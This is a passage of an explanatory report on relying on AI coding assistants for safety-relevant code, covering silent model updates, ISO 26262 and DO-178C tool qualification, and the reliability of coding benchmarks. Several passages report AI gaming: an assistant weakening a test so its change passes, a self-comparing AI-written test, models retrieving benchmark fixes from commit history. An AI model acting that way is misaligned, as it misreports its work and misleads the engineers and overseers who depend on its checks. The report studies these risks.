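# Relying on AI coding assistants for safety-relevant code, and what silent model updates do to that reliance

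## Coding assistants and the safety-relevant code they edit

A coding assistant is a product that uses a language model to write or change software. Early ones completed the line a programmer was typing. Current ones accept a request in ordinary English, search a whole repository (a project's files and their history), change several files and run the tests. *Generative AI in Software Development*, a report by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the Union's large border and police IT systems, sorts the products into three tiers: assistants inside an existing code editor, editors built around a model, and agents, which take a task description and carry out the steps while the developer reviews the result. The tiers overlap, as with GitHub Copilot, which started with line completion and now also has an agent mode.

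Engineers use AI coding assistants on web pages and also on code where a mistake can hurt someone. Teams that work on safety-relevant code need a reason to rely on the assistant's output, and that reason has to hold even though the provider can change the assistant without changing the product's name.

### Two kinds of safety-relevant code

Some code can injure people when it fails, such as the code that controls a car's anti-lock brakes. The controller reads a speed sensor at each wheel many times a second. When one wheel slows far more sharply than the car, the controller releases brake pressure there so that the tyre grips again. A damaged sensor cable can produce readings just like those of a locking wheel, so the controller first tests whether the readings are plausible. It checks for a reading that changes faster than a real wheel could, such as a drop from 80 km/h to zero in a hundredth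 of a second, and for a wheel whose speed differs from the other three for longer than braking or cornering would explain. If it finds a fault, it switches off the anti-lock function, lights a warning lamp and leaves the driver with ordinary brakes.

If this check accepts a false reading, the controller may release the brake on a wheel that was gripping well, and the car takes longer to stop. If it rejects good readings, the driver loses anti-lock braking, perhaps on ice.

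The other kind is code that AI developers use to train, test or monitor models. One example is a script that scores a dangerous-capability test, which measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. The script might give the model a hundred tasks, work out from the logs which ones it solved, and report a percentage. The developer compares that percentage with a threshold above which it adds safeguards. If an edit made the script count every run with an incomplete log as a failure, the percentage could fall without anything crashing, and the developer could release a model with weaker safeguards than its abilities call for. This error is easier to miss than a faulty warning lamp, which an engineer can test by unplugging a wheel sensor, because nobody knows the true percentage in advance. And since AI developers let their own models write a growing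 share of their code, the model under test may be closely related to the one that edited the script.

### From request to merge

Suppose drivers complain to the brake team that the warning lamp comes on in tight bends, where the outer wheels turn faster than the inner ones because they travel further. An engineer asks the assistant to stop the false alarms.

The assistant then works in a loop. *How Claude Code works*, the AI developer Anthropic's guide to its coding assistant, divides this loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The assistant searches for the file that contains the plausibility check and reads it, along with the functions that call it and the existing tests. Whatever it reads goes into the context, the text from which the model produces its next step. The assistant may then propose a plan; Claude Code has a mode for exploring and planning without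 editing any source file. Next it edits the code, perhaps making the permitted difference between wheels grow with the steering angle. It runs the tests, and if one fails, the error message goes into the context and the assistant edits again. One task can involve dozens of such actions in sequence.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that the simplest form of this loop stops when, by the model's own assessment, the task is complete or more information is needed. No outside check is required.

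The outside checks begin after the assistant or the engineer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the shared code that shows every altered line. Servers automatically build the software and run the team's tests, a colleague reviews the altered lines, and someone authorized to do so merges them into the product. The conditions are stricter for safety-critical code. *Generation and Verification* (2026), a study of an assistant on active projects at the automotive supplier AUMOVIO, lists them as review, a trace back to a stated requirement, and a check before the change enters the repository.

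Maintainers of ordinary software merge most of what agents propose. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 closed pull requests that five agents produced in 489 popular open-source Python repositories. Maintainers merged 7,293 of them, or 77%. The rate ranged from 38% for Devin to 90% for OpenAI's Codex, which heavily influences the average because it supplied nearly two-thirds of the requests. A merge shows only that a maintainer accepted the code, not that the code is correct.

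In the brake example, the assistant might widen the permitted difference at every steering angle, including on straight roads. The lamp would then stay off in bends and the existing tests would pass, but the system would miss a sensor that reads 20 km/h too low on a motorway. A reviewer who checked only whether the reported symptom was gone would approve the change.

### How common this is in embedded software

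The surveys of embedded software (software inside devices such as cars, pumps and industrial controllers) do not single out safety-relevant code, so none of them gives a sound figure for it. The survey with the clearest method is from Black Duck (2025), which sells application-security products. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 785 development and security professionals for it in June 2025. According to their answers, 89.3% of organisations were using coding assistants. Black Duck also reports that a quarter of the organisations prohibit the assistants, and that three-quarters of those admit developers use them anyway. The 89.3% must therefore include prohibited use, because at most 75% of organisations allow the assistants.

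The number is also more than a year old, and the use of agents has grown since. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey covering all kinds of software and jobs, 59% of respondents used agents at work, compared with 31% in the company's 2025 survey.

A smaller poll by RunSafe Security, another vendor, covered more than 200 people who work on embedded systems for critical infrastructure in the US, the UK and Germany. Smart Industry's *AI is well out of experimental stages and into embedded operational reality* reports that 80.5% of respondents use AI tools in embedded development while 83.5% have put AI-generated code into production, so some must have done so without currently using the tools. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* adds that no respondent avoids AI entirely, which raises the question of how RunSafe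 found its respondents. AI use seems widespread at firms that make embedded software, but it is unknown how many of them let an assistant work on code like the brake check.

### What stands behind the product name

When the brake engineer types a request, the answer depends on the served configuration, which is the model and everything else behind the product name at that moment. Several parties control this configuration.

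| Layer | What it contains | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, fixed in training, that determine which output the model makes likely | The model's developer |
| Inference software | The programs that run the weights and pick each piece of output, plus classifiers that screen for misuse | Whoever hosts the model: its developer or a cloud provider |
| Routing | The rules that send a request under a given name to a particular model and server | The host; the team chooses which name to use |
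| Harness | The system prompt (standing instructions to the model), the tools, the handling of memory | The assistant's vendor; the team can add instructions of its own |
| Settings | How much work the model puts into a task, what it may do without asking | The vendor sets the defaults; the team can override them |

The vendor of a coding assistant and the developer of its model may be different companies. Copilot, for example, lets users choose among models from several developers, so a change in its behaviour can come from either the vendor or the model developer.

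Teams that want stability ask for a pinned version, an identifier that the provider says will keep serving the same model, whereas an alias moves to newer models over time. Nobody can tell the two apart by name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while the similar-looking `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a pinned snapshot. OpenAI's `gpt-5.6` is an alias that sends requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`, according to the company's *Changelog*. An alias can also point to different models on different services at the same time. In May 2026, `opus` in Claude Code led to Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's own service, Opus 4.7 on the company's platform at Amazon Web Services, and Opus 4.6 on three other cloud services. Two brake engineers with identical instructions could therefore have been working with different models if they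 used different cloud accounts.

Pinning a model identifier fixes only part of the system. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights or configuration of an existing identifier, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. The company says a user who notices a difference on a previously stable identifier should suspect the infrastructure first.

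The lower rows of the table are easy to underrate. Claude Code has an effort setting, which governs how long the model works on a task. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* recommends raising it when the assistant has skipped a file or failed to run the tests, and those omissions would worry the brake team. Anthropic also picks the default, and it announced a new one for Opus 4.7 in *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. The team can set its own value if it knows the setting exists.

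### Why the same request can give different code twice

A language model produces a function one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the inference software draws one and appends it. If a short function has twenty places where two continuations are possible, one with probability 0.95 and the other with 0.05, two runs agree at any one place with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and at all twenty with probability 0.905²⁰, or about 14%. Most differences will be harmless, such as a different variable name, but one could change "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" in the plausibility check.

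Agents increase the variation between runs, because an early difference in which file the assistant opens changes what the model reads afterwards. Always choosing the most likely token removes the deliberate randomness, but usually not all variation. Servers process many users' requests together, and how they are grouped can change the rounding in the arithmetic enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

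OpenAI's *Backward compatibility* describes model outputs as "by their nature variable" and advises developers to use pinned model versions and write their own tests. Embedded engineers find this variability hard to accommodate. The habits of safety engineering developed around tools such as compilers, which turn source code into machine code and normally give the same output for the same input as long as their version and settings stay the same. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026), an interview study with ten senior experts at four companies, identifies strict demands for determinism, reliability and traceability as the field's particular difficulty with generative tools.

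Random variation in an assistant's output also makes the effects of an update harder to detect. If the assistant solves a task on Monday and fails it on Tuesday, chance alone may explain the difference.

### Three ways to justify reliance

A team can justify leaving some of a coding assistant's output unchecked by showing that the tool is trustworthy. Safety standards formalize this as tool qualification, and error rates measured on programming tasks offer an informal version. In both cases, evidence from one set of tasks may not carry over to a brake controller in a particular company's code.

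Another way is to check everything the assistant produces, as though a stranger had sent it in. The tool's record then matters much less, and the team needs evidence about the checks, such as which faults tests catch, what a mathematical proof can rule out, and how much a tired reviewer overlooks. The AUMOVIO developers tended towards this approach. *Generation and Verification* reports that they did not fully trust the assistant's output despite its scores, and that they used its code verification function most, including on code they had written themselves. Checking takes time, and a team that checks everything may find that the assistant saves it little.

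Or the team can limit what the assistant may change. It might allow edits to documentation and diagnostic tools and forbid them in the directory that holds the plausibility check. The team then needs evidence that the limit holds, which depends on where it is set. An instruction typed into the conversation is a weak limit because when a long session fills the context, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that early instructions can get lost. Permission modes are firmer. In manual mode, the assistant asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, auto mode is the built-in default for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, and a team that had relied on the old default would have to notice the change. A rule on the repository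 server that rejects any unapproved change to the brake directory does not depend on the assistant.

A silent update is a change to the served configuration that alters the assistant's behaviour before users hear of it. Providers have made such changes, which affect some of these justifications more than others. A server-side rule keeps working after the update. Tests and reviews of merged code also keep their value, because that code has not changed. New code changes still go through the same checks, but reviewers who had learned where the old configuration tended to go wrong may now be looking in the wrong places.

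Trust in the tool has no such protection, because it rests on the tool's past behaviour. Suppose the brake team has logged 300 changes by the assistant and found no faults. If every change has the same independent chance p of a fault, the probability of 300 faultless changes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. The team can then claim, with 95% confidence, a fault rate of at most 1%. But this assumes that the same configuration will produce the next change. After a silent update the true rate may be higher or lower, and the team will keep quoting 1% even though it has no observations of the updated assistant.

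## How safety standards decide whether a tool can be trusted

Engineers relied on fallible tools long before language models. A compiler can turn correct source code into wrong machine code, and a test tool can report a pass for a test that never ran. The tool qualification rules in engineers' safety standards determine how far a team may trust such tools.

The main standards for industrial code are ISO 26262 for road vehicles, IEC 61508 for industrial electronics in general and DO-178C for aircraft software. *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* (2011) noted that safety standards shared no common approach to tools. The standards still differ on how much credit a team gets for checking a tool's output, and the case for using a coding assistant depends largely on that credit.

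### Impact, detection and confidence in ISO 26262

Under part 8, clause 11 of ISO 26262, a team classifies each tool by what it does in a particular project. *Tool Qualification*, a glossary from the software vendor itemis, explains that the company using the tool is responsible for classifying it, because the result depends on the use case and the process around it. The vendor of a coding assistant therefore cannot supply one class that applies to every project.

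The team first determines the tool impact (TI). A tool gets TI1 if its errors cannot put a fault into the product or let an existing fault go undetected. It gets TI2 if they can, or if the team cannot tell. An assistant that drafts meeting minutes is TI1, while one that edits the brake controller's code is TI2.

The team next rates tool error detection (TD), its confidence that its process will prevent or catch the tool's errors. Siemens, which sells engineering software, describes TD1 as high confidence, TD2 as medium and TD3 as "all other cases". Many vendors call TD3 "low", but Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* points out that it covers everything outside TD1 and TD2, and is the safe choice for a team that cannot justify either.

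The two results together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TCL1 tools need no qualification, and the others do. The name can be misleading, because a TCL1 tool is not necessarily a good tool. If it has TI2, the confidence comes from the checks around it. Validas' *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* says that TCL1 means the team does not trust the tool and checks its output, which can cost more than qualifying it. Validas sells qualification, so it has an interest in that comparison. Its guide also describes checking everything manually, but automated checks count too if they detect the tool's errors with high probability.

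The standard lists four qualification methods for TCL2 and TCL3. It recommends all four at every automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a scale of risk from A (lowest) to D (highest). The last two columns show where it highly recommends a method.

| Method | What the team has to show | TCL3 | TCL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Earlier use of the same version for a comparable purpose, with records of its errors | ASIL A, B | ASIL A to C |
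| Evaluation of the tool's development process | The tool's maker followed a recognized process | ASIL A, B | ASIL A to C |
| Validation of the tool | The tool meets its specified requirements, and the team has analysed its errors | ASIL C, D | ASIL D |
| Development under a safety standard | The maker built the tool to requirements like those for safety software | ASIL C, D | ASIL D |

A good record of use therefore counts for less as the danger grows. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1?* warns against making TCL1 the goal for every tool, since a TCL2 or TCL3 tool is acceptable once the team has qualified it.

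### Changing the process instead of the tool

Because the level depends on the surrounding process, a team can lower it by adding checks. *ISO 26262*, a paper by Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, applies this approach to a real chain of 37 tools for automotive software. Four of its five authors worked at Validas. The paper uses the 2011 edition of the standard of the same name, which has since been revised.

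They split the chain into 136 use cases and listed what could go wrong in each. Then they looked for countermeasures, either checks that detect an error after it happens or restrictions that prevent it, such as ruling out some of the tool's functions. In the original process, 11 tools were rated TCL2 or TCL3. Most of the extra countermeasures took little effort, such as logging every compiler call and having someone inspect the log for wrong options. With these in place, 10 of the 11 tools reached TCL1 and one remained at TCL2.

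The analysis took two days per tool on average. The authors assume that qualifying a tool takes ten days, so qualifying the 12 tools flagged by a quick default classification would take 120 days. They compare this with 60 days for their own method, but that figure includes the analysis of only 25 tools. Including all 37 brings the total to 84 days, which is still less than 120. The authors add that qualification may take much longer than ten days if no ready-made kit exists for the tool, which would make the added checks more attractive.

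### Classifying the assistant that edits the brake check

A wrong edit to the plausibility check can put a fault into the product, so this use case has TI2. The team lists the potential errors:

- The assistant allows too large a difference between wheels on straight roads.
- It weakens an existing test so that its own change passes.
- It alters another function in the same file.

Suppose the team verifies the output fully. An engineer who has not seen the assistant's code writes tests from the requirement. On a test bench, the tests feed the controller false readings, including a sensor that reads 20 km/h too low on a straight road. A server rule blocks any edit to existing tests until a second engineer approves it. A reviewer reads every changed line, and the team reruns all of the module's tests. If the team can argue that these checks catch each listed error with high probability, the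 use case gets TD1 and the assistant gets TCL1, which means the assistant does not have to be qualified even though its reliability has not been shown.

Some months later, the assistant has caused no trouble and bench time is scarce, so the team drops the bench tests for its edits. Now only the reviewer can catch an overly wide limit before it reaches the car, and the reviewer may be looking mainly at the complaint about bends. The detection level for that error worsens to TD2, or to TD3 if the team cannot argue for medium confidence. A tool takes the worst level among its errors, so the assistant moves to TCL2 or TCL3 although it has not changed. If the brake function is rated ASIL D, the highly recommended methods are validating the tool and developing it under a safety standard.

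The months without trouble are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the bench tests were running at the time and any errors they caught never reached the car. To argue from experience, the team would need to know how many faulty edits the assistant made, including those the checks caught, and not just how many faults were found in the product.

Qualifying a tool saves more time when the tool rarely changes, because qualification applies to a particular version and configuration. In a hypothetical case where an assistant makes 100 edits a year and each needs a half-day bench run, dropping the runs would save 50 days. If qualification took ten days, as Slotosch and colleagues assume, the team would still gain 40. A team that had to repeat the whole qualification five times a year would gain nothing.

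The same assistant can have a different tool confidence level (TCL) for each job. If it writes the bench tests as well as the code, errors in the tests could hide errors in the code. Slotosch and colleagues warn that such common-cause failures can also occur when a team adds a second tool as a safeguard, because two compilers may share the component that reads source code. Similarly, two language models trained on much the same public code may both misread a requirement in the same way. LHP, an engineering-services firm, advises companies to determine the level explicitly for each AI workflow rather than assume TCL1.

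### Aviation and industrial systems

In aviation, a team decides whether a tool needs qualification before classifying it. Under DO-178C, the team must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. A team that carries out all the required verification on the assistant's code therefore doesn't have to qualify the assistant.

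Otherwise the team applies one of three criteria. The criterion and the software level together determine which of five tool qualification levels (TQLs) applies. Software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effect would be minor. The companion standard DO-330 sets out the work for each TQL.

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
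| 1: the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software and could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: the tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the team uses its output to justify cutting other verification or development steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: the tool could fail to detect an error within its intended use | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

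An assistant that writes unverified code for a level A flight-control system would need TQL-1, the most demanding tool qualification level. The tool's maker would have to document its requirements, design and tests almost as rigorously as those of the flight software itself. Partly checking the tool's output reduces the qualification requirements less than it would under ISO 26262 because, as Slotosch and colleagues note, the aviation classes do not depend on whether another step in the process might catch the tool's error.

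IEC 61508 sorts the tools that engineers use during development into three classes:

- **T1** tools produce nothing that can contribute to the executable code, as with a plain text editor.
- **T2** tools support testing or verification. They can miss a defect but cannot create one in the executable software.
- **T3** tools produce output that contributes to the executable code, directly or indirectly, as an optimizing compiler does.

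A coding assistant that edits the brake check would be T3, the class that requires evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. If that evidence is missing, the team needs effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults could cause in the finished system. Fully verifying the code the assistant writes could help show that those failures are controlled, but the assistant would still be T3. Slotosch and colleagues read the standard as leaving no way to avoid qualification for T3 tools, which is slightly too strong given this fallback.

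The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on computer software assurance is only marginally relevant here. It covers software that device manufacturers use in production or in their quality system, and recommends scaling checks to the risk of a failure. It mentions development tools, but only as support for that software. It doesn't cover software inside a medical device, so it has no category for an assistant that edits an infusion pump's firmware.

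### Why a hosted model fits the methods badly

Whichever method a team chooses, it must first record what it is qualifying. Bagnara, in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Devel*, lists the tool's identity, its configuration, the use case, the environment it runs in and the highest ASIL involved. Bagnara works at the University of Parma and at BUGSENG, which sells code-analysis tools. Validas' *Ensure Your AI Application is Compliant and Safe* adds that the team must then use the tool under the conditions in which it was classified and qualified, which a safety manual sets out.

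A team using a hosted assistant can record the product name, a model identifier and its own settings. It cannot fully record the request routing or the safety classifiers, which the provider controls and may change without changing the model identifier. The entry for "configuration" is therefore incomplete, and each of the four methods also has its own problems.

Confidence from use counts only for the version the team used. That suits a compiler that a company has kept unchanged for five years, but not a hosted assistant.

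The team needs access to the development process to evaluate it. Even with full access, the team could not trace much of the model's behaviour to a design decision and a review, as it could with conventional software, because that behaviour comes from training on data.

Validation requires testing a tool against a specification, but no specification defines the correct output for an assistant that accepts any request in English. A team could specify one narrow task, such as adding range checks to a sensor interface, and test the assistant thoroughly on it. Because the output varies between runs, the team would have to estimate an error rate rather than just record a pass, and the standard's tables don't include an acceptable rate.

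The team cannot apply the last method, development under a safety standard, itself, because the provider would have had to build the model that way from the beginning.

Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*, reaches a similar conclusion on behalf of Wind River, which sells operating systems for safety-critical devices. He argues that AI results are probabilistic and do not really fit the predictability of qualification processes. He also asks whether anyone can estimate how often an AI tool raises false alarms or misses real errors. Until the standards change, he proposes keeping a human in the loop.

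Some of these obstacles come from hosting and others from the model itself. A team that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own servers can freeze the version, record the whole configuration and, with care, make the output repeatable. The model then no longer changes unexpectedly, but the team still has no specification for it and no list of its known failure modes. A frozen model can make the same mistake every time it receives a certain request, and nobody may know which request that is.

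### The comparison with compilers

Defenders of coding assistants can point out that almost nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, even though compilers have bugs. Programmers accepted this decades ago. If they don't need to inspect a compiler's output line by line, they might not need to inspect an assistant's either.

Safety engineers do not trust a compiler without evidence. Sightsys' *Solidsands* (2026) argues that treating a compiler as a black box is no longer acceptable in functional safety, though Sightsys is a partner of Solid Sands, which sells compiler tests. A presentation at LLVM (2025), the widely used open-source project behind many compilers, gives an independent indication of the work involved. It proposes a safety group that would analyse known bugs, provide specifications, find missing tests and contribute to the quality of each release. The presentation treats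 these as tasks the community still has to organize.

The product's own tests also check the compiler. Slotosch and colleagues describe a compiler defect that makes the compiled product behave wrongly. A test that compares the product's output with reference values will very likely catch it. But if the same defect damages the compiled test program, the test may pass when it should fail. Running the tests at least once with a different compiler guards against that.

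This part of the comparison also applies to coding assistants, because tests of the finished controller can catch faults whether they come from an engineer, an assistant or a compiler. But compilers and assistants differ in what counts as a correct output. A programming language has a definition, so an engineer can show that a compiler mistranslated a line by comparing the result with what the line means. A request to stop false alarms in bends doesn't specify how large a difference between wheels is safe, so the assistant chooses a number, which only someone who knows the brakes can judge.

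A known compiler defect usually has a recognizable trigger, such as one optimization setting applied to one kind of loop, which a safety manual can list so that engineers avoid it. A coding assistant's mistakes have no such clear trigger. The compiler precedent therefore supports skipping line-by-line inspection only where a team has comparable evidence: a fixed version, a definition of correct output, a record of known faults and tests of the result. Teams can test a coding assistant's output, but the other evidence is missing or incomplete.

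### A proposed toolchain with AI in most positions

*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes a way to use AI widely without qualifying the models. Slotosch, the founder of Validas and lead author of the 37-tool study, wrote it for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. In his toolchain, AI designs the software architecture, writes the code and test cases, and takes part in reviews. He classifies every AI tool and validates the AI's output with conventional verification, such as static analysis and code coverage measurement. Human intervention would be kept to a minimum.

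Static analysis examines code without running it and finds errors such as reading a variable before setting it. Code coverage measures which parts of the program the tests have executed. Both are repeatable and independent of the language model, which makes them suitable as checks under ISO 26262. But neither shows whether the brake team's limit is right. A limit that is too wide can be written in flawless C, and tests can execute every line of that code while comparing the results with the wrong expected values. If AI also wrote those test cases, the common-cause problem returns. In the brake example, human intervention would still be needed at least in deciding what the tests should expect.

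Slotosch calls the concept primarily theoretical and says it lacks practical experience. Some practical work exists on a smaller scale. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had language models write C++ for an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. Their pipeline ran static verification, tests and simulation on the code and returned the results to the model for another attempt. They report that it generated code automatically while ensuring the code met the safety requirements. This shows that such a pipeline can work for one function, but a tool classification also needs an argument about the errors the pipeline's checks would miss.

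### Where AI may sit in a certified process

The most common position among practitioners is that AI output may enter a certified process if the team verifies it as thoroughly as any other work. The ELISA Project, which promotes the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, recorded this as the working assumption at its June 2026 workshop in London. Under it, teams use AI, keep a human in the loop and claim no credit for its output until the standards cover such use. Seres (2025) takes the same position for aerospace in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*. He considers DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs" and wants teams to trace every AI-generated item and record whether someone has reviewed it. His company, Astra Labs, sells software for managing that kind of process.

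Ladkin (2025), a safety consultant, is more dismissive in *AI Hallucination Cases*. Asked whether code from a language model can satisfy these standards, he gives "no" as the quick answer. He points to more than 50 documentation requirements in part 3 of IEC 61508 and says that, as far as he knows, none of the standards provides for such code. This is a strong objection to having a model produce both the code and the documentation by itself. It is weaker when a team lets an assistant draft a function and then produces the evidence itself, because the engineers would be doing the work the standard requires.

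Qt's *AI in Safety-Critical Development* (2026) proposes a stricter boundary for verification tools. It argues for keeping AI out of the analysis pipeline altogether, so that conventional software finds the problems and AI only helps developers act on them. Qt sells such an analyser, Axivion, and promotes it in *Axivion for AI-Powered Workflows* as containing no AI. The argument is still sound, because later checks may catch an assistant's bad code, but there may be nothing left to catch a fault that the last check misses. Validas makes the same distinction for machine-learning projects. Tools that train a model can often be rated TCL1 because later tests examine the result, while the tools that run those tests typically need TCL3.

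Seres gives an example of a faulty AI-written test. The test should compare a temperature function's result with a known correct value, but it gets the expected value by calling the same function. It therefore compares the function with itself and can never fail, though it looks like a valid test and would raise the coverage figure.

Even when the analyser itself contains no AI, AI can affect verification if people let it decide which findings they read. Static analysis of the Linux kernel reports millions of violations of MISRA, a set of rules for safer C code. At the ELISA workshop, Eli Gurvitz described how NVIDIA is experimenting with AI to sort them. If engineers never look at the violations the AI marks as harmless, the AI has become part of the verification, and an error in its sorting can hide a real defect. An AI reviewer that only adds warnings to a complete human review carries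 much less risk. Another speaker, Nicola Di Miscio, recommended tuning such reviewers to miss as little as possible, even if that means more false alarms.

A separate rule checker can still share a weakness with the assistant. The checker in *Generation and Verification* runs independently of code generation, but the assistant uses the same rules internally, so a mistake in a rule would affect both.

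*Culture Clashes*, a 2026 analysis of language models in safety-critical engineering, classifies their uses by impact, observability of the result, and autonomy of the model. Impact and observability correspond roughly to TI and TD. Autonomy has no counterpart in the ISO 26262 table, but it affects detection in practice. A reviewer is more likely to miss an error when an agent changes twenty files than when it suggests one line.

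### What the draft standards will cover

Standards bodies are working on rules for AI tools. The first step was ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), whose scope includes AI systems that engineers use to design and develop safety functions. According to Validas, the report treats AI that only assists engineers as one level less critical than AI that makes automated decisions during development and so influences the code or tests that enter the product. An agent whose edits go into the brake code would belong to the more critical group.

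Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. Part 1 covers the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page from the German standards body DIN. Appendix C matters most for coding assistants because, as ELISA Project's *AI-based Tooling* notes, it deals with the classification and qualification of AI tools.

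Validas' *Oscar Slotosch Leads Germany's Delegation for AI Tool Qualification* (2025) reported that, ahead of a June meeting, the working group had not agreed whether other standards should refer to the appendix or whether it needed revision. As head of the delegation, Slotosch has influence over rules that could create demand for the services of the qualification firm he founded, though standards committees commonly draw their experts from industry. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Perforce's *AI in Avionics*, a webinar that the code-analysis vendor held with Validas, already applies the emerging requirements to AI development tools.

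The aviation draft, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers machine learning inside aircraft and air-traffic systems, such as a model that helps a system recognize a runway. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to models that engineers train in advance on labelled data and that do not learn in operation, and it excludes the two most critical software levels, A and B. The two organizations were then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Publication would not create a separate class for coding assistants, so an avionics team that wants to skip verifying an assistant's code would still have to qualify the assistant under DO-330.

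## What measurements say about the assistants' reliability

A team that wants to skip some of its checks needs to know how often the assistant gets a change wrong. The brake team would need that rate for its own code, the kind of request it makes and the configuration it uses today. Published measurements come from other code, mostly open-source Python, and often from models that have since been replaced. They still help, because benchmarks show what an assistant can do under fixed conditions, studies of pull requests show what happened to its work in real projects, and incident reports show which failures are possible.

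### What a benchmark score counts

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatically marked answers. The tasks in early benchmarks were to write short, self-contained functions. According to eu-LISA, Codex, an early OpenAI model, solved 28.8% of the problems in one such benchmark, HumanEval. Problems of this kind are now too easy to distinguish between leading models.

SWE-bench uses real bugs instead. For each task, the model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Two sets of hidden tests then run on the result. One set, which fails on the old code, checks that the bug is gone. The other, which passes on the old code, checks that the change broke nothing those tests cover. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

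SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench with 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. Engineers screened the tasks by hand in 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI describes it as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known repositories. Most early models solved about 2% of the original SWE-bench, and by February 2026 the best score on the Verified subset was 80.9%.

The brake team's request, like these tasks, consists of a complaint and a repository. But programmers who already knew the right fix wrote the benchmark's tests. The brake team has no such tests for a new change until somebody works out what difference between wheels to permit and writes the tests.

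### Why OpenAI abandoned two benchmarks

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the tests required a detail that the bug report didn't mention. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer chose, so a model that fixes the bug with a function of any other name fails.

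OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that its model struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks it found flawed make up 16% of all 500, and it did not audit 362 of the 500.

Flaws of this kind make models look worse than they are, but contamination, meaning that a model has seen the tasks or their solutions in training, makes them look better. The benchmark draws on public projects that many model developers also use as training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's identifier. This memorization does not help a model work on unpublished code, such as that of a company's brake controller.

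OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after a second audit, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task, and the engineers counted 249 broken tasks.

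Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. This is the worst of the flaws for safety-relevant code because it hides errors. The engineers considered it the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1% in their review. An edit that silences the warning lamp by widening the limit everywhere would be such an incomplete fix.

Some models also looked up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports on an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. The audit found that in 63% of the tasks Claude Opus 4.8 solved at its "Max" setting, the model had retrieved the existing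 fix from the commit history or the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Because the score fell by only 14.1 percentage points, the model could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

These figures date from June 2026, and Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5. When three tasks in ten are broken, a lead of a few points may reflect the tests more than the models, and newer scores on the same tasks would have the same problem. eu-LISA still calls SWE-bench Verified state of the art in its report, so a team that picks an assistant based on such a summary may be relying on a score that OpenAI no longer considers meaningful.

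### Passing the tests and passing review

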